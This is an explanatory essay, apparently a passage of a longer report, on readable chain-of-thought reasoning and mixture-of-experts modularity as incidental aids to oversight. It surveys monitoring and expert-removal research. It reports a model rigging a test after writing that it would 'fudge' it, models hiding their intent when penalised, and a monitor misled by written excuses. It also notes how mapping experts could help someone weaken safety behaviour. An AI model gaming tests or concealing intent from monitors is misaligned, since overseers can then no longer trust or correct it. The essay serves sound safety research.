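# Readable reasoning and mixture-of-experts modularity as incidental safety properties

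## What is an incidental safety property?

An incidental safety property is a feature of an AI system that helps people oversee or correct the system, but that developers adopted for another reason, usually capability or cost. Engine noise is a similar case in cars. Carmakers built engines for power, and the noise happened to warn pedestrians that a car was coming. Electric motors supply the power with much less noise, so most of that warning is gone. Two features of large language models fit the definition. Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer, and people can read it. Many models also contain separate sub-networks, called experts, and some researchers hope to use that division to inspect or remove particular knowledge.

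The word "incidental" refers to how a feature came about. Refusal training, in which developers teach a model to decline dangerous requests, is not incidental because its purpose was safety from the start. A feature can stop being incidental, because developers may begin to protect it once they depend on it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, describes a wider class of properties that make oversight of today's systems work but are "contingent". Its examples are text-based reasoning, models' limited ability to game evaluations, and internal representations that humans can interpret.

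### Some vocabulary

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes it one token at a time. Nearly all of the most capable models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers that represents a token, mixes in information from earlier tokens, transforms the result and passes it to the next layer. Training a model means adjusting its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine what each layer does.

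Most of a model's general knowledge comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts tasks, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

A chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer or action. A reasoning model is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long CoT. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) defines a CoT monitor as an automated system that reads this text along with other relevant information and flags whatever looks suspicious or harmful. The developer can then block the action, replace it with a safer one or look more closely. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell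 from the available evidence what a model is doing or will do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes down its intention to cheat, which is more monitorable than one that leaves it out.

In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) architecture, experts are the many parallel sub-networks inside a layer. The router is a small learned component that chooses which few experts process each token.

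### What designed safety costs

Incidental properties attract safety researchers because deliberately building a safety property into a model takes considerable resources. For example, in *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed a pretraining method that lets a developer later delete a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. They reserved a small part of every layer for the subject. When a training example was labelled as belonging to that subject, only the reserved part could learn from it. When an example was labelled harmless, they switched the reserved part off, so that the rest of the model learned to work without it. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero, which removed much of the model's knowledge of the subject.

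The test used a model of 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. The removal was harder to undo than that of a leading method that suppresses knowledge after pretraining. An attacker retraining the model on biology text needed 92 million tokens to bring it back to the baseline, compared with 13 million for the other method. But the model also learned everything else about 6% less compute-efficiently. If that figure carried over to a $100 million training run, the developer would pay about $6 million for the option of deleting one subject. A test on a model this small cannot establish the figure for frontier models.

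Other designs are far less efficient. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of their models' weights to zero during training so that a person could trace the models' workings by hand. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, which left each neuron with a handful of connections. The part of the model responsible for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. They could fully describe the 12 nodes and 9 connections that one model uses to choose the right quotation mark to close a string in code. But they call such models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and think they are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability.

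Researchers use the terms "safety tax" and "alignment tax" for what a developer gives up to make a model safer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term narrowly, for the general performance a model loses when developers fine-tune it on safety data. The same idea applies to extra compute and to changes in architecture. A developer that makes these sacrifices bears the full loss and falls behind rivals that don't, while most of the benefit of a safer model goes to other people. Developers will therefore probably be slow to adopt safety methods that change pretraining or architecture.

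That argument rests on incentives, and it has at least one exception. Shilov and colleagues note that frontier developers increasingly filter dangerous material out of pretraining data, even though filtering also removes harmless data. One filter they cite caught 98% of the hazardous biology material it was meant to catch, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous, and it removed over 8% of the training data. Developers do sometimes accept such drawbacks, but they seem more willing to do so when a safety step leaves the architecture and training procedure unchanged.

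A developer gets an incidental safety property at no extra cost, because it wanted the design for other reasons. Keeping the property can cost more. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, examines a choice between a larger model that reasons briefly and a smaller one that reasons at length. The two can match in capability, and the smaller one is easier to monitor but uses more compute to run. A developer that picks the smaller model because it is easier to monitor is paying for that property. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo call this the "monitorability tax", meaning what it costs a developer to preserve monitorability, compared with what society gains.

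### The two cases

Developers adopted mixture of experts (MoE) for efficiency. An ordinary transformer uses all its weights on every token. If a layer instead holds 64 experts and the router picks two, about 97% of the expert weights in that layer sit idle for that token. The developer can therefore make the model much larger without a matching rise in computation per token. The design also raised a hope for safety. If one expert held most of what a model knows about virology, for example, overseers could watch that expert, or delete it and leave the rest alone. Shilov and colleagues count MoE among the inspirations for knowledge localisation, the family of methods that includes theirs. Those methods enforce the separation of knowledge during training. A standard MoE model does not, so whether its experts specialise by subject has to be tested. MoE models are called "sparse" because they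 use few experts per token, but Gao and colleagues class them as weight-dense, unlike the sparse models they trained, because almost all the weights are nonzero. Using fewer experts per token does not by itself untangle the connections inside an expert.

Developers built reasoning models because models solve harder problems when they work through them in text. This also gave overseers a record that they had not asked for. In his talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected AI agents to reason in high-dimensional vectors, where people could judge behaviour but see nothing of goals or plans. "But we were lucky," he says of what happened instead. Delaney and colleagues describe a model that was given a software task and altered a test so that faulty code would pass. It had first written in its chain of thought that it would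 "fudge" the test. Overseers already use written reasoning in this way, but it is less clear that they use experts. OpenAI reports that it monitors its frontier models across most deployment settings, including every internal deployment in which models use tools, and that it evaluates monitorability during training and before release.

### Three questions for both cases

An incidental safety property has some protection if the capability gain depends on it, because a developer who removed it would lose performance. If the property merely accompanies whatever produces the gain, it lasts only until someone finds a more efficient way to get the same gain. A reasoning model might benefit from the readable English itself, or from the extra steps of computation it performs while writing. A mixture-of-experts model saves computation by running few of its weights per token, and the saving could be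 just as large if each expert handled an arbitrary mix of tokens.

An incidental safety property helps overseers if it gives them information they can use. Being able to read a model's reasoning does not guarantee that they can catch misbehaviour with it. Part of the difficulty is that a chain of thought may not be faithful, meaning that it may not fully reflect the computation that produced the answer. A chain of thought can still be monitorable without being fully faithful, because an incomplete account can reveal a plan to cheat. The evidence for written reasoning is favourable on the whole. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that monitors with access to the chain of thought do better in practical settings than monitors that see only actions.

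A monitor may also miss more violations when it can read a model's reasoning. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes a UK AISI simulation in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, checked records of another, GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. Plausible written excuses may have misled the monitor, but OpenAI's documentation neither explains the drop in detection nor gives the number of records compared, so the result is only a warning. For mixture-of-experts models, the corresponding test is whether an overseer can learn anything about what the model knows or intends from which experts were active, and whether deleting an expert removes the knowledge people wanted gone.

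Training and commercial incentives can both weaken an incidental safety property. Optimization pressure is training's tendency to make any change that raises the training score, even to features that nobody meant to change. For example, a chain of thought can become harder to read if less readable text leads to better answers. In mixture-of-experts models, developers usually add a rule that spreads tokens evenly over the experts to keep the hardware busy, and an even spread need not follow the boundaries between subjects. Delaney and colleagues point out that a shift away from human language might deliver comparable performance at lower cost. Even if all developers prefer to keep readable reasoning, each might abandon it for fear of being outcompeted. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could take away the insight into models that readable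 reasoning provides.

### Existing now and lasting

Tests on current models can establish that an incidental safety property exists today. Claiming that it will survive the next design change requires a reason to think future designs will keep whatever makes the property hold, and good test results don't provide one. Conversely, expecting readable reasoning to disappear within a few years is not in itself a reason to ignore what it reveals now.

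UK AISI judges that existing oversight techniques largely work well on today's systems, but it identifies more than twenty ways they could degrade. Its work draws on interviews with 25 experts, who disagreed about, among other things, whether models that reason in internal vectors will replace those that reason in text. The full report, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode without effective intervention. It recommends that developers preserve the means of oversight "by design", and a property preserved that way would no longer be incidental.

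Design changes relevant to the second claim are already under way. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, OpenAI recently changed its architecture so that models can compute for longer before each token of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable but may make their reasoning less transparent. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) tracked how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their chain of thought says, as indirect signs that models may be harder to monitor. They found that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase control over the text. They call these measures imperfect, but think that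 together they indicate models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

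## Do mixture-of-experts models give overseers something they can use?

Anyone who holds the weights of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model can record which experts processed each token and can switch any of them off. An ordinary transformer has no ready-made parts like these. The experts help overseers only if the model has divided its knowledge among them in ways that people recognise, which standard training does not require.

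### From router scores to active parameters

In an ordinary transformer layer, a single feed-forward network transforms each token separately. An MoE model usually replaces that network with many smaller ones, the experts. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, set out the standard calculation. The router stores one row of numbers per expert. It multiplies a token's vector, x, by each row to get a score for each expert, and keeps the K highest scores. A function called softmax turns those scores into positive weights that add up to one. Only the K selected experts process the token, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of their results:

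y = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_K E_K(x)

E₁(x) is the output of the first selected expert and g₁ is its weight. Suppose a layer has four experts, K is 2, and the scores for one token are 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0. The router keeps the first two. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 7.39 and 2.72, and divides each by their total, which gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two experts are not run for this token. The next layer has its own experts and its own router, which makes a new selection. Some models also include shared experts, which process every token. He and colleagues argue that shared experts absorb what all inputs have in common, so the routed experts only need to learn the differences.

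*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria, 2026) reports that Command A+, an open-weight model from Cohere, has 218 billion parameters, of which 25 billion are active for any one token. Each token runs through one shared expert and eight of the 128 routed experts. Eight out of 128 is about 6%, but 25 billion out of 218 billion is more than 11%, because some parts of the model run on every token. If all layers have the same layout, these figures imply that about 206 billion parameters are in the routed experts and about 12 billion are always active. Each token uses a sixteenth of the 206 billion, or roughly 13 billion, plus the 12 billion. The computation per token is therefore close to that of an ordinary 25-billion-parameter model, although the hardware still has to store all 218 billion parameters.

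The idea dates back to work in the early 1990s, according to He and colleagues. Shazeer and colleagues revived it in 2017 with sparse routing, in which only a few experts run for each input. Some later models, such as the Switch Transformer of Fedus and colleagues, replaced a transformer's feed-forward networks with experts. Developers have since built MoE models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion.

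### Load balancing and specialisation

Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, give two reasons why developers prevent this. First, experts that receive more tokens early in training improve faster, attract still more tokens and come to dominate their layer, wasting the rest of the parameters. Second, developers place experts on different chips, and the other chips have to wait for an overloaded expert to finish.

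The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the training objective. In the form that Qiu and colleagues credit to the Switch Transformer, with N experts, it is

loss = N × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + … + f_N P_N)

where f₁ is the fraction of tokens in a batch that go to expert 1, and P₁ is the average probability that the router gives expert 1 over the same batch. Training cannot adjust f directly because it is a count, but it can adjust P, and the penalty is largest when both are high for the same expert.

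A router that sends each token to one of four experts might learn one subject per expert: code, law, biology and poetry. For a code token, it gives the code expert a probability of 0.85 and each of the others 0.05. If a batch contains only code, all tokens go to one expert and the penalty is 4 × 1 × 0.85, or 3.4. A router that spread those tokens evenly would score 1.0, so training on that batch pushes the router to send code to the law, biology and poetry experts as well. If a batch contains the four subjects in equal parts, each expert gets a quarter of the tokens with an average probability of 0.25, and the same specialised router scores 1.0.

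Qiu and colleagues point out that most open-source training software calculated the load-balancing loss on micro-batches, the small portions of data that each group of chips processes at once, which often hold a handful of texts from a single domain. They instead counted expert use across the global batch, which mixes many domains, and trained models of 3.4, 15 and 43 billion parameters. With micro-batch balancing, experts were chosen about equally often whatever the subject, and no expert in their comparison took more than 15% of the tokens from code or mathematics. With global-batch balancing, many experts took more than 20% of the mathematics tokens.

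The models also got better. The 43-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, rose from 55.0 to 57.3. The change added less than 3% to training time per step under suitable settings. Calculating the loss on small random samples drawn from the global batch gave nearly the same improvement, which showed that the mixture of subjects mattered rather than the number of tokens counted.

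Some large developers have since adopted looser balancing. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) reports that Qwen3, Alibaba's model family, balances over the global batch, while DeepSeek-V3 balances mainly by adjusting the router's scores directly. Looser balancing helps experts specialise, but developers adopted it for performance. If a future method performs better but scatters subjects across experts again, developers will have the same reason to switch to it.

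Balancing over the global batch also makes it hard for a rare subject to have its own expert. If a model has 128 experts, activates eight per token and uses them evenly, each expert handles about 6% of tokens. If virology made up 0.25% of the training text, an expert reserved for it would receive only one twenty-fifth of that share, and the balancing rule would push the router to fill the rest with other material. The subjects that overseers most want to isolate are probably too rare to fill an expert of their own.

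Other ordinary training decisions also affect how much experts specialise. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) measures specialisation by the harm done when one expert's output is set to zero. In small models with 128 experts, repeating the training data 32 times made that harm 2.3 times as large as a single pass did. Dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced it. Chance also affects specialisation. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained small transformers on arithmetic from five random starting points. The match between experts and operations averaged 0.28, with a standard deviation of 0.20, on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). In the clearest run, one expert received 88% of the tokens for one operation, but an overseer could not have counted on getting that run.

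### What overseers would need from experts

To watch or delete particular knowledge, overseers would have to find the experts responsible, inspect them and remove them. Each step requires more of the model than the one before. Overseers can find the right experts only if the knowledge is concentrated in a few of them. To inspect those experts, they need a description of what the experts do that holds on text they have not yet examined. Removal works only if the targeted knowledge disappears, the rest of the model keeps working, and a little retraining does not bring the knowledge back.

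Specialisation can emerge from ordinary training, or developers can impose it by controlling which parts of the model learn from which data. Only the emergent kind would be an incidental safety property. Imposing specialisation takes extra work and usually reduces performance somewhat, so it is a designed safety measure, even in an MoE.

### What researchers find inside ordinary experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence on emergent specialisation. Neurons are the individual numbers that a feed-forward network computes on the way to its output. In ordinary models, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to interpret. Herbst and colleagues trained simple classifiers on 12 models to detect 58 concepts, such as parts of speech or elements of computer code, from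 a limited number of neurons. If one neuron is enough to detect a concept, that neuron is largely dedicated to it. Classifiers for MoE experts often came close to their best accuracy with a single neuron, while classifiers for ordinary networks usually needed more.

The difference was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts per token. Mixtral-8x7B, which uses a quarter of them, had less clearly separated concepts than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. Developers have been moving towards sparser routing for performance reasons, so capability and inspectability would be improving together. The comparison somewhat favours experts, because Herbst and colleagues searched every expert in every layer for the best match and tested each expert only on tokens that the router had already sent to it. A comparison within the OLMo family partly addresses this concern, since an MoE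 model with about 7 billion total parameters, 1 billion of them active, did better than an ordinary model with 7 billion.

They then analyzed whole experts. For each one, they gave a language model the 20 passages on which the expert had contributed most and asked it to describe the expert in one sentence. A second model used the description to pick out new passages that suited the expert. Most experts scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect. One expert in the OLMoE model closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another continues patent and legal documents, and an expert in Qwen3 completes the names of Iranian provinces and districts. Herbst and colleagues conclude that most experts perform narrow tasks, though some do look like subject specialists. An overseer looking for "the biology expert" would find many experts with small tasks, such as completing the ending of a chemical name.

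The check on cause and effect was limited. It used sentences written to trigger the described behaviour of 30 experts in OLMoE, and measured how much each expert pushed the model towards the expected word. The targeted expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer, and in 80% of cases it did not run at all on sentences written for other experts. This shows that the experts contribute to the predicted words, but not what the model would do without them.

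In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested removal on single facts. Their method uses questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. They asked obscure factual questions, such as which species first made stone tools, in 12 to 42 languages and looked for experts that were more active when the answer was right. They left out experts that were active on many questions, because those probably do general work. Then they switched off the experts they had identified and asked again.

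The experiment used two models with about 6,000 experts each and switched off an average of about 20 experts per question. This made 48.0% of previously correct answers wrong in GLM-4.5-Air and 35.5% in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Switching off the same number of random experts made only 4 to 5% wrong. Switching off the experts identified for a different question made about 7% wrong, so the identified experts mattered for particular facts and not just for question answering in general.

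This is good evidence that some facts depend on a few experts, but it falls well short of what removing those facts would require. GLM-4.5-Air lost the answer in every language for only 69 of 381 questions. The method also needs facts that the model knows unreliably. Switching off the experts had much less effect where a model answered correctly in more than 80% of languages. Dangerous knowledge that a model has learned well would probably fall into that group. Bandarkar and colleagues also found that switching experts off sometimes corrected a wrong answer, which they take as a sign that models can reach the same fact by another route. The experts they located may also help the model retrieve a fact without storing the fact themselves.

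Removing a whole subject is harder still because it contains many facts. In GLM-4.5-Air, identifying the experts for 381 questions produced nearly 7,800 selections, but the model has only 5,760 experts, so some must contribute to more than one fact. Deleting every expert that contributes to virology would also remove many unrelated facts.

### Testing whole capabilities

Salomone and colleagues asked whether Command A+ has groups of experts devoted to a capability or a language. They recorded which experts were most characteristic of mathematics, code, general reasoning, Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and chose a group of 16 for each before running any removal test. Choosing the groups in advance matters because anyone who tries many combinations will find some that look modular by luck.

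They then blocked each group and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text on each subject. A group counted as a module if blocking it hurt prediction on its own subject more than blocking 16 random experts did, and if the harm to any other subject was at most a third of the harm to its own. They applied these tests under a lenient rule, which used the measured values as they stood, and a strict rule, which also allowed for statistical uncertainty.

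| Group blocked | Rise in loss on its own subject | Threshold from random groups | Largest rise elsewhere | Lenient rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Pass | Pass |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | Pass, narrowly | Fail |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | Fail | Fail |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | Pass | Fail |
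| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | Fail, narrowly | Fail |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | Fail | Fail |

Only Arabic passed both tests. Blocking its experts raised the model's perplexity on Arabic, roughly the number of words it is choosing between, from 8.2 to 49. Blocking five of the six groups affected their own subjects more than chance would explain, so these experts were contributing to those subjects, though most also had other functions.

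Whether the other groups looked separate also depended on how Salomone and colleagues measured it. Spanish looked like a clean module on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia articles, blocking the Spanish experts also made the model worse at Arabic. Mathematics looked separate when they measured how well the model predicted written solutions. But when the model had to solve problems, blocking the mathematics experts lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on mathematics and by 11 on a general exam. Those tests were small, with 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because it has its own script and vocabulary, whereas mathematics and code share reasoning machinery with everything else.

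The result covers one model, and the groups did not include dangerous knowledge or safety behaviour. Salomone and colleagues identify the experts in a group by number and describe blocking them at every layer, which seems to mean blocking the same 16 numbers in each layer. If so, the test could miss a module whose experts have different numbers in different layers, because nothing in training links expert 30 in one layer to expert 30 in the next. They also ran their method on Qwen3-30B-A3B and recovered the separate language and task experts that earlier work had found. The result they report for Qwen3 is about which experts the router used, so it shows that the routing analysis can detect groups but is weaker support for the removal test.

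### Why routing can mislead

Routing data are easy to collect, but an expert that receives most of the mathematics tokens is not necessarily the one the model relies on for mathematics. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether routing data predict the effect of removing an expert. They compared that effect in three models with four common measures, including how often the router selects an expert and how much weight it gives that expert. They found a reliable link in only one layer of one model. In early layers, the experts were so redundant that it hardly mattered which one they removed.

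The mismatch has several causes. Another expert may be able to do the same job, so blocking the usual one changes little. An expert can also receive a token and add almost nothing to the output, which is why Herbst and colleagues ranked passages by the size of an expert's contribution rather than by the router's weight alone. Finally, an expert that handles mostly mathematics may still be needed for the smaller number of other tokens it receives, so removing it does wide damage even though its routing looks specialised.

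The router is also simple. It multiplies each token's vector by fixed rows of numbers, so tokens with similar vectors go to similar experts. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that this similarity is enough to explain which experts tokens share. Code and poetry will usually go to different experts because their vectors differ, even if the model has no separate mechanism for each. The paper also found that deeper layers used nearly identical experts for unrelated inputs, especially in reasoning models. If that holds generally, a record of active experts would be least useful to overseers in reasoning models, the kind they most need to understand.

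Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, offer a way to reconcile these findings. They tested six models on text from domains such as mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each domain, they selected the 6.25% of neurons that contributed most to a layer's output, taking account of the router's weight. Two samples from the same domain shared 58 to 74% of their selected neurons, while samples from different domains shared 15 to 24%. Random selection would give an overlap of about 6%. The higher overlap within domains clearly shows that the models are organised partly by domain.

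Domain neurons sit in experts that also contain neurons for other domains. Zhou and colleagues found that 66 to 83% of the neurons selected for only one domain were in experts where that domain had more than its expected share. Those experts made up 13 to 23% of the total. So an expert can have more than the expected share of medical neurons, receive more medical text than other experts, and still contain much that is unrelated to medicine. Task format also affected which neurons were selected. Multiple-choice questions and free writing on similar content shared only about 35% of their top neurons, so a set of "medical neurons" found with exam questions may miss a good part of what the model uses when it writes medical advice.

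These studies appear to conflict mostly because they tested different things. Herbst and colleagues found narrow functions, and Bandarkar and colleagues found experts that matter for single, fragile facts. Salomone and colleagues looked for whole capabilities and mostly did not find them. All three results could hold in a model that stores many small functions in identifiable places and combines them in overlapping ways to do anything large. Zhou and colleagues' mixed experts are consistent with this explanation.

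Herbst and colleagues hold that people can describe most experts in a sentence, whereas *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* says that patterns of specialisation resist human interpretation. Some of this remaining disagreement may come from the descriptions, which the language model wrote from the passages where each expert was most active. A description can fit those passages well but cover little else that the expert does. Researchers could settle much of this by removing described experts and checking whether the mixture-of-experts model loses the abilities their descriptions predict and no others.

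The findings so far support overseers using experts as a starting point for research into a model, but not treating an active expert as a warning sign or assuming that deleting one removes the model's knowledge of a subject. If the useful unit turns out to be the neuron, MoE loses much of its advantage, because ordinary transformers also have neurons.

### Imposing the separation

Developers can make knowledge separate during training instead of hoping it does so by itself. Most current methods build on gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. A gradient specifies how each weight should change after a training example, and gradient routing blocks some of those changes based on the example's label.

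Shilov and colleagues tested a variant of gradient routing on biology articles, keeping knowledge of the subject in a reserved, removable part of the network. This works better than filtering the training data when labels are wrong, as many are in a huge collection of text. If a dangerous document slips through a filter, the whole model learns from it. With gradient routing, the model already handles that subject in the reserved part, so even an unlabelled document mostly changes the reserved weights. Shilov and colleagues found that less knowledge leaked into the rest of the network in larger models, though the largest in that test had only 64 million parameters.

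In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to several subjects at once. They added a small module for each subject to every feed-forward network and trained it mainly on that subject's text. A developer can switch modules on or off to offer different versions of one model, such as one with virology for a vetted laboratory and one without it for the public. They tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. In a separate series of models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the method's results stayed close to those of data filtering as size increased. Training five versions this way took a fifth of the computation that five separately filtered models would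 need.

The method made training somewhat less efficient. In an early test on children's stories, the core of the model performed as well as an ordinary model that had received 94% as much training. The researchers also tested whether removed knowledge would return with only a mild attack, about half a million tokens of retraining, and they expect a better-resourced attacker to recover part of it. More important here, the modules look like experts but do not depend on MoE. The base model is an ordinary transformer with no learned router, and the developer's labels determine where knowledge goes.

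*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds on MoE with a method that works on pretrained models. The method adds eight new experts to each MoE layer, copied from existing experts that the model uses more for hazardous text than for general text. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts. General text cannot use the new experts, so the original experts learn to process it without them. Additional penalties train the router to send hazardous text, and only hazardous text, to the new experts. The developer then removes the new experts from the public version and can keep the full version for authorised users.

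On Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2 to 32.4%, where guessing gives 25%. MMLU fell from 82.4 to 77.2, with much of the loss in biology and health questions. On another model, Intern-S2, cutting out the new experts alone lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3%, while cutting out the same number of random experts left it at about 79%. The new experts held relevant knowledge, but so did the rest of the model. Jin and colleagues used a conventional unlearning method, which disrupts the model's internal response to hazardous text, to remove most of what was left.

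They also compared how well the removal survived 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning. On Qwen3.5, the biology score rose back from 44.1 to 78.3% with the best competing method, and from 32.4 to 42.8% with theirs. This comparison is limited because in their method the developer fine-tunes the model with the hazardous experts attached, so that those experts absorb related updates, and removes them afterwards. That realistically tests a developer's own training before release, but not the effect of retraining the public version, which no longer has those experts to absorb updates. Protection also varied between models in their test, and on Intern-S2 the score rose from 29.6 to 55.0%.

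Another approach is to build experts to be easier to read from the start. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) limits each expert to writing to the model's internal state in one direction, and routes tokens by the angle between vectors. Even with this design, it classes only 15% of the experts as clear specialists in categories such as time, geography or finance.

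MoE makes these methods more convenient. Its experts can be individually identified, developers can add or remove them without redesigning the model, and a router already directs inputs to them. This incidental benefit is real but smaller than researchers had hoped. Separating knowledge still requires labelled data and extra training, and it reduces general ability somewhat, so a developer has to want the separation enough to accept these drawbacks.

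### Whether developers use it

None of these studies describes a frontier developer using experts to oversee a deployed model, either by watching which ones are active or by deleting them. Developers are involved in the research, however. Several of Shilov's co-authors and two of Roland's work at Anthropic, and Bandarkar and colleagues did their work partly at Google Research. Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, mention more interpretable models as a benefit of global-batch balancing, but present the method mainly as a way to improve performance. No use of experts for oversight is publicly established, though a developer could be doing this internally without having published it.

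Better maps of experts would help overseers, but Herbst and colleagues warn that the ability to locate a function could also help someone who wants to weaken a model's safety behaviour, and this matters most for open-weight models, whose experts anyone can alter.

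## Why do models reason in readable text, and what do overseers gain from it?

Overseers can read a model's written reasoning without first working out which parts of the network do what, as they would have to with the experts in a mixture-of-experts model. In an early version from 2021, researchers trained language models to write the intermediate steps of a calculation on a "scratchpad" before giving the result. By 2022, researchers had found that a prompt could elicit such steps without this training. When they showed a large model a few worked solutions, or asked it to think step by step, it wrote out its reasoning and solved more problems. This became known as chain-of-thought prompting. Korbak and colleagues note that it made models more capable and moved more of the relevant computation into natural language.

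Developers used reinforcement learning to train reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025) to write out their reasoning without being prompted to. The reward depends mainly on the final answer, so training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to lead to good answers.

This also changed what the text can reveal. A prompted model's reasoning is part of its ordinary output, which developers train to look helpful and harmless. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes a reasoning model's CoT as a private space where training does not punish the model for what it writes. The model can therefore write things there that it has learned to leave out of its answers, including an intention to cheat. Developers can lose this advantage by training against the CoT's contents. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), penalising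 "bad thoughts" led models to hide their intent while most of the misbehaviour continued.

### Why writing lets a model compute for longer

Writing helps partly because of how a transformer is built. In a model with 100 layers, each layer needs the output of the layer below it, so the model performs 100 steps in sequence for each token, however hard the question is. A longer prompt doesn't change this. A 1,000-token prompt requires 100,000 layer computations, but the model processes the tokens in parallel, so the computation is still only 100 steps deep. Layer 60 can use what layer 59 produced for earlier tokens, but its own results can't go back down to layer 10.

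Some problems need more sequential steps than a model can perform in a single pass. Suppose a puzzle starts with a number and applies 500 rules in turn, each depending on the previous result. If every rule takes at least one layer and there is no shortcut, a 100-layer model cannot finish the puzzle in one pass.

It can finish if it writes. At the top of the stack, the model turns its result into a token. That token then becomes part of the input and enters at layer 1, so the next pass can start from what the last one worked out. The longest possible chain of steps grows with every token:

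- With no written text: 1 pass × 100 layers = 100 sequential steps
- With 1,000 written tokens: 1,000 passes × 100 layers = 100,000 sequential steps

The second figure is a maximum, which the model reaches only if each token depends on the one before. Each token also carries little information, at most about 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, while the model's internal state at each layer consists of thousands of numbers. The model can therefore pass information back to the first layer only a few words at a time.

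The words must also vary with the reasoning. If the model wrote the same filler word 1,000 times, the extra passes would let it do more computation in parallel but would not lengthen its chain of steps, because the same word would enter at layer 1 whatever the model had worked out. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the CoT as working memory. They argue that on any task that needs enough sequential reasoning, a transformer must put information into the text and use it later. But the model can still take up to 100 steps that overseers don't see between one written token and the next.

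### Why people can read it

The depth argument requires only that the tokens carry information, not that they be in English. A model could use "apple" to mean "carry the one" and solve the puzzle just as well. People can read the text because the model learned to predict human writing in pretraining and still tends to write that way when reinforcement learning begins. Korbak and colleagues call this a "natural language prior". They combine the two points in the externalized reasoning property, which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks transformers must use the CoT as working memory, and that by default humans can understand it.

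The first half of that property, that models write out their reasoning, is more secure than the second, that people can read it. The first follows from the architecture. An ordinary transformer would do worse on hard problems if it couldn't write, so developers have a reason to let it. The second depends on a habit, and the model gains nothing from being understood by people. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* points out that human language is not maximally compressed, so training that favours short reasoning could in principle push models towards a more efficient language of their own. The architecture could also change, since a looped model adds sequential steps without writing anything.

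Readability is therefore the incidental safety property of written reasoning, because it accompanies the gain but doesn't cause it. So far, models' habit of reasoning in readable text has been strong enough for overseers to use.

### Necessity and propensity

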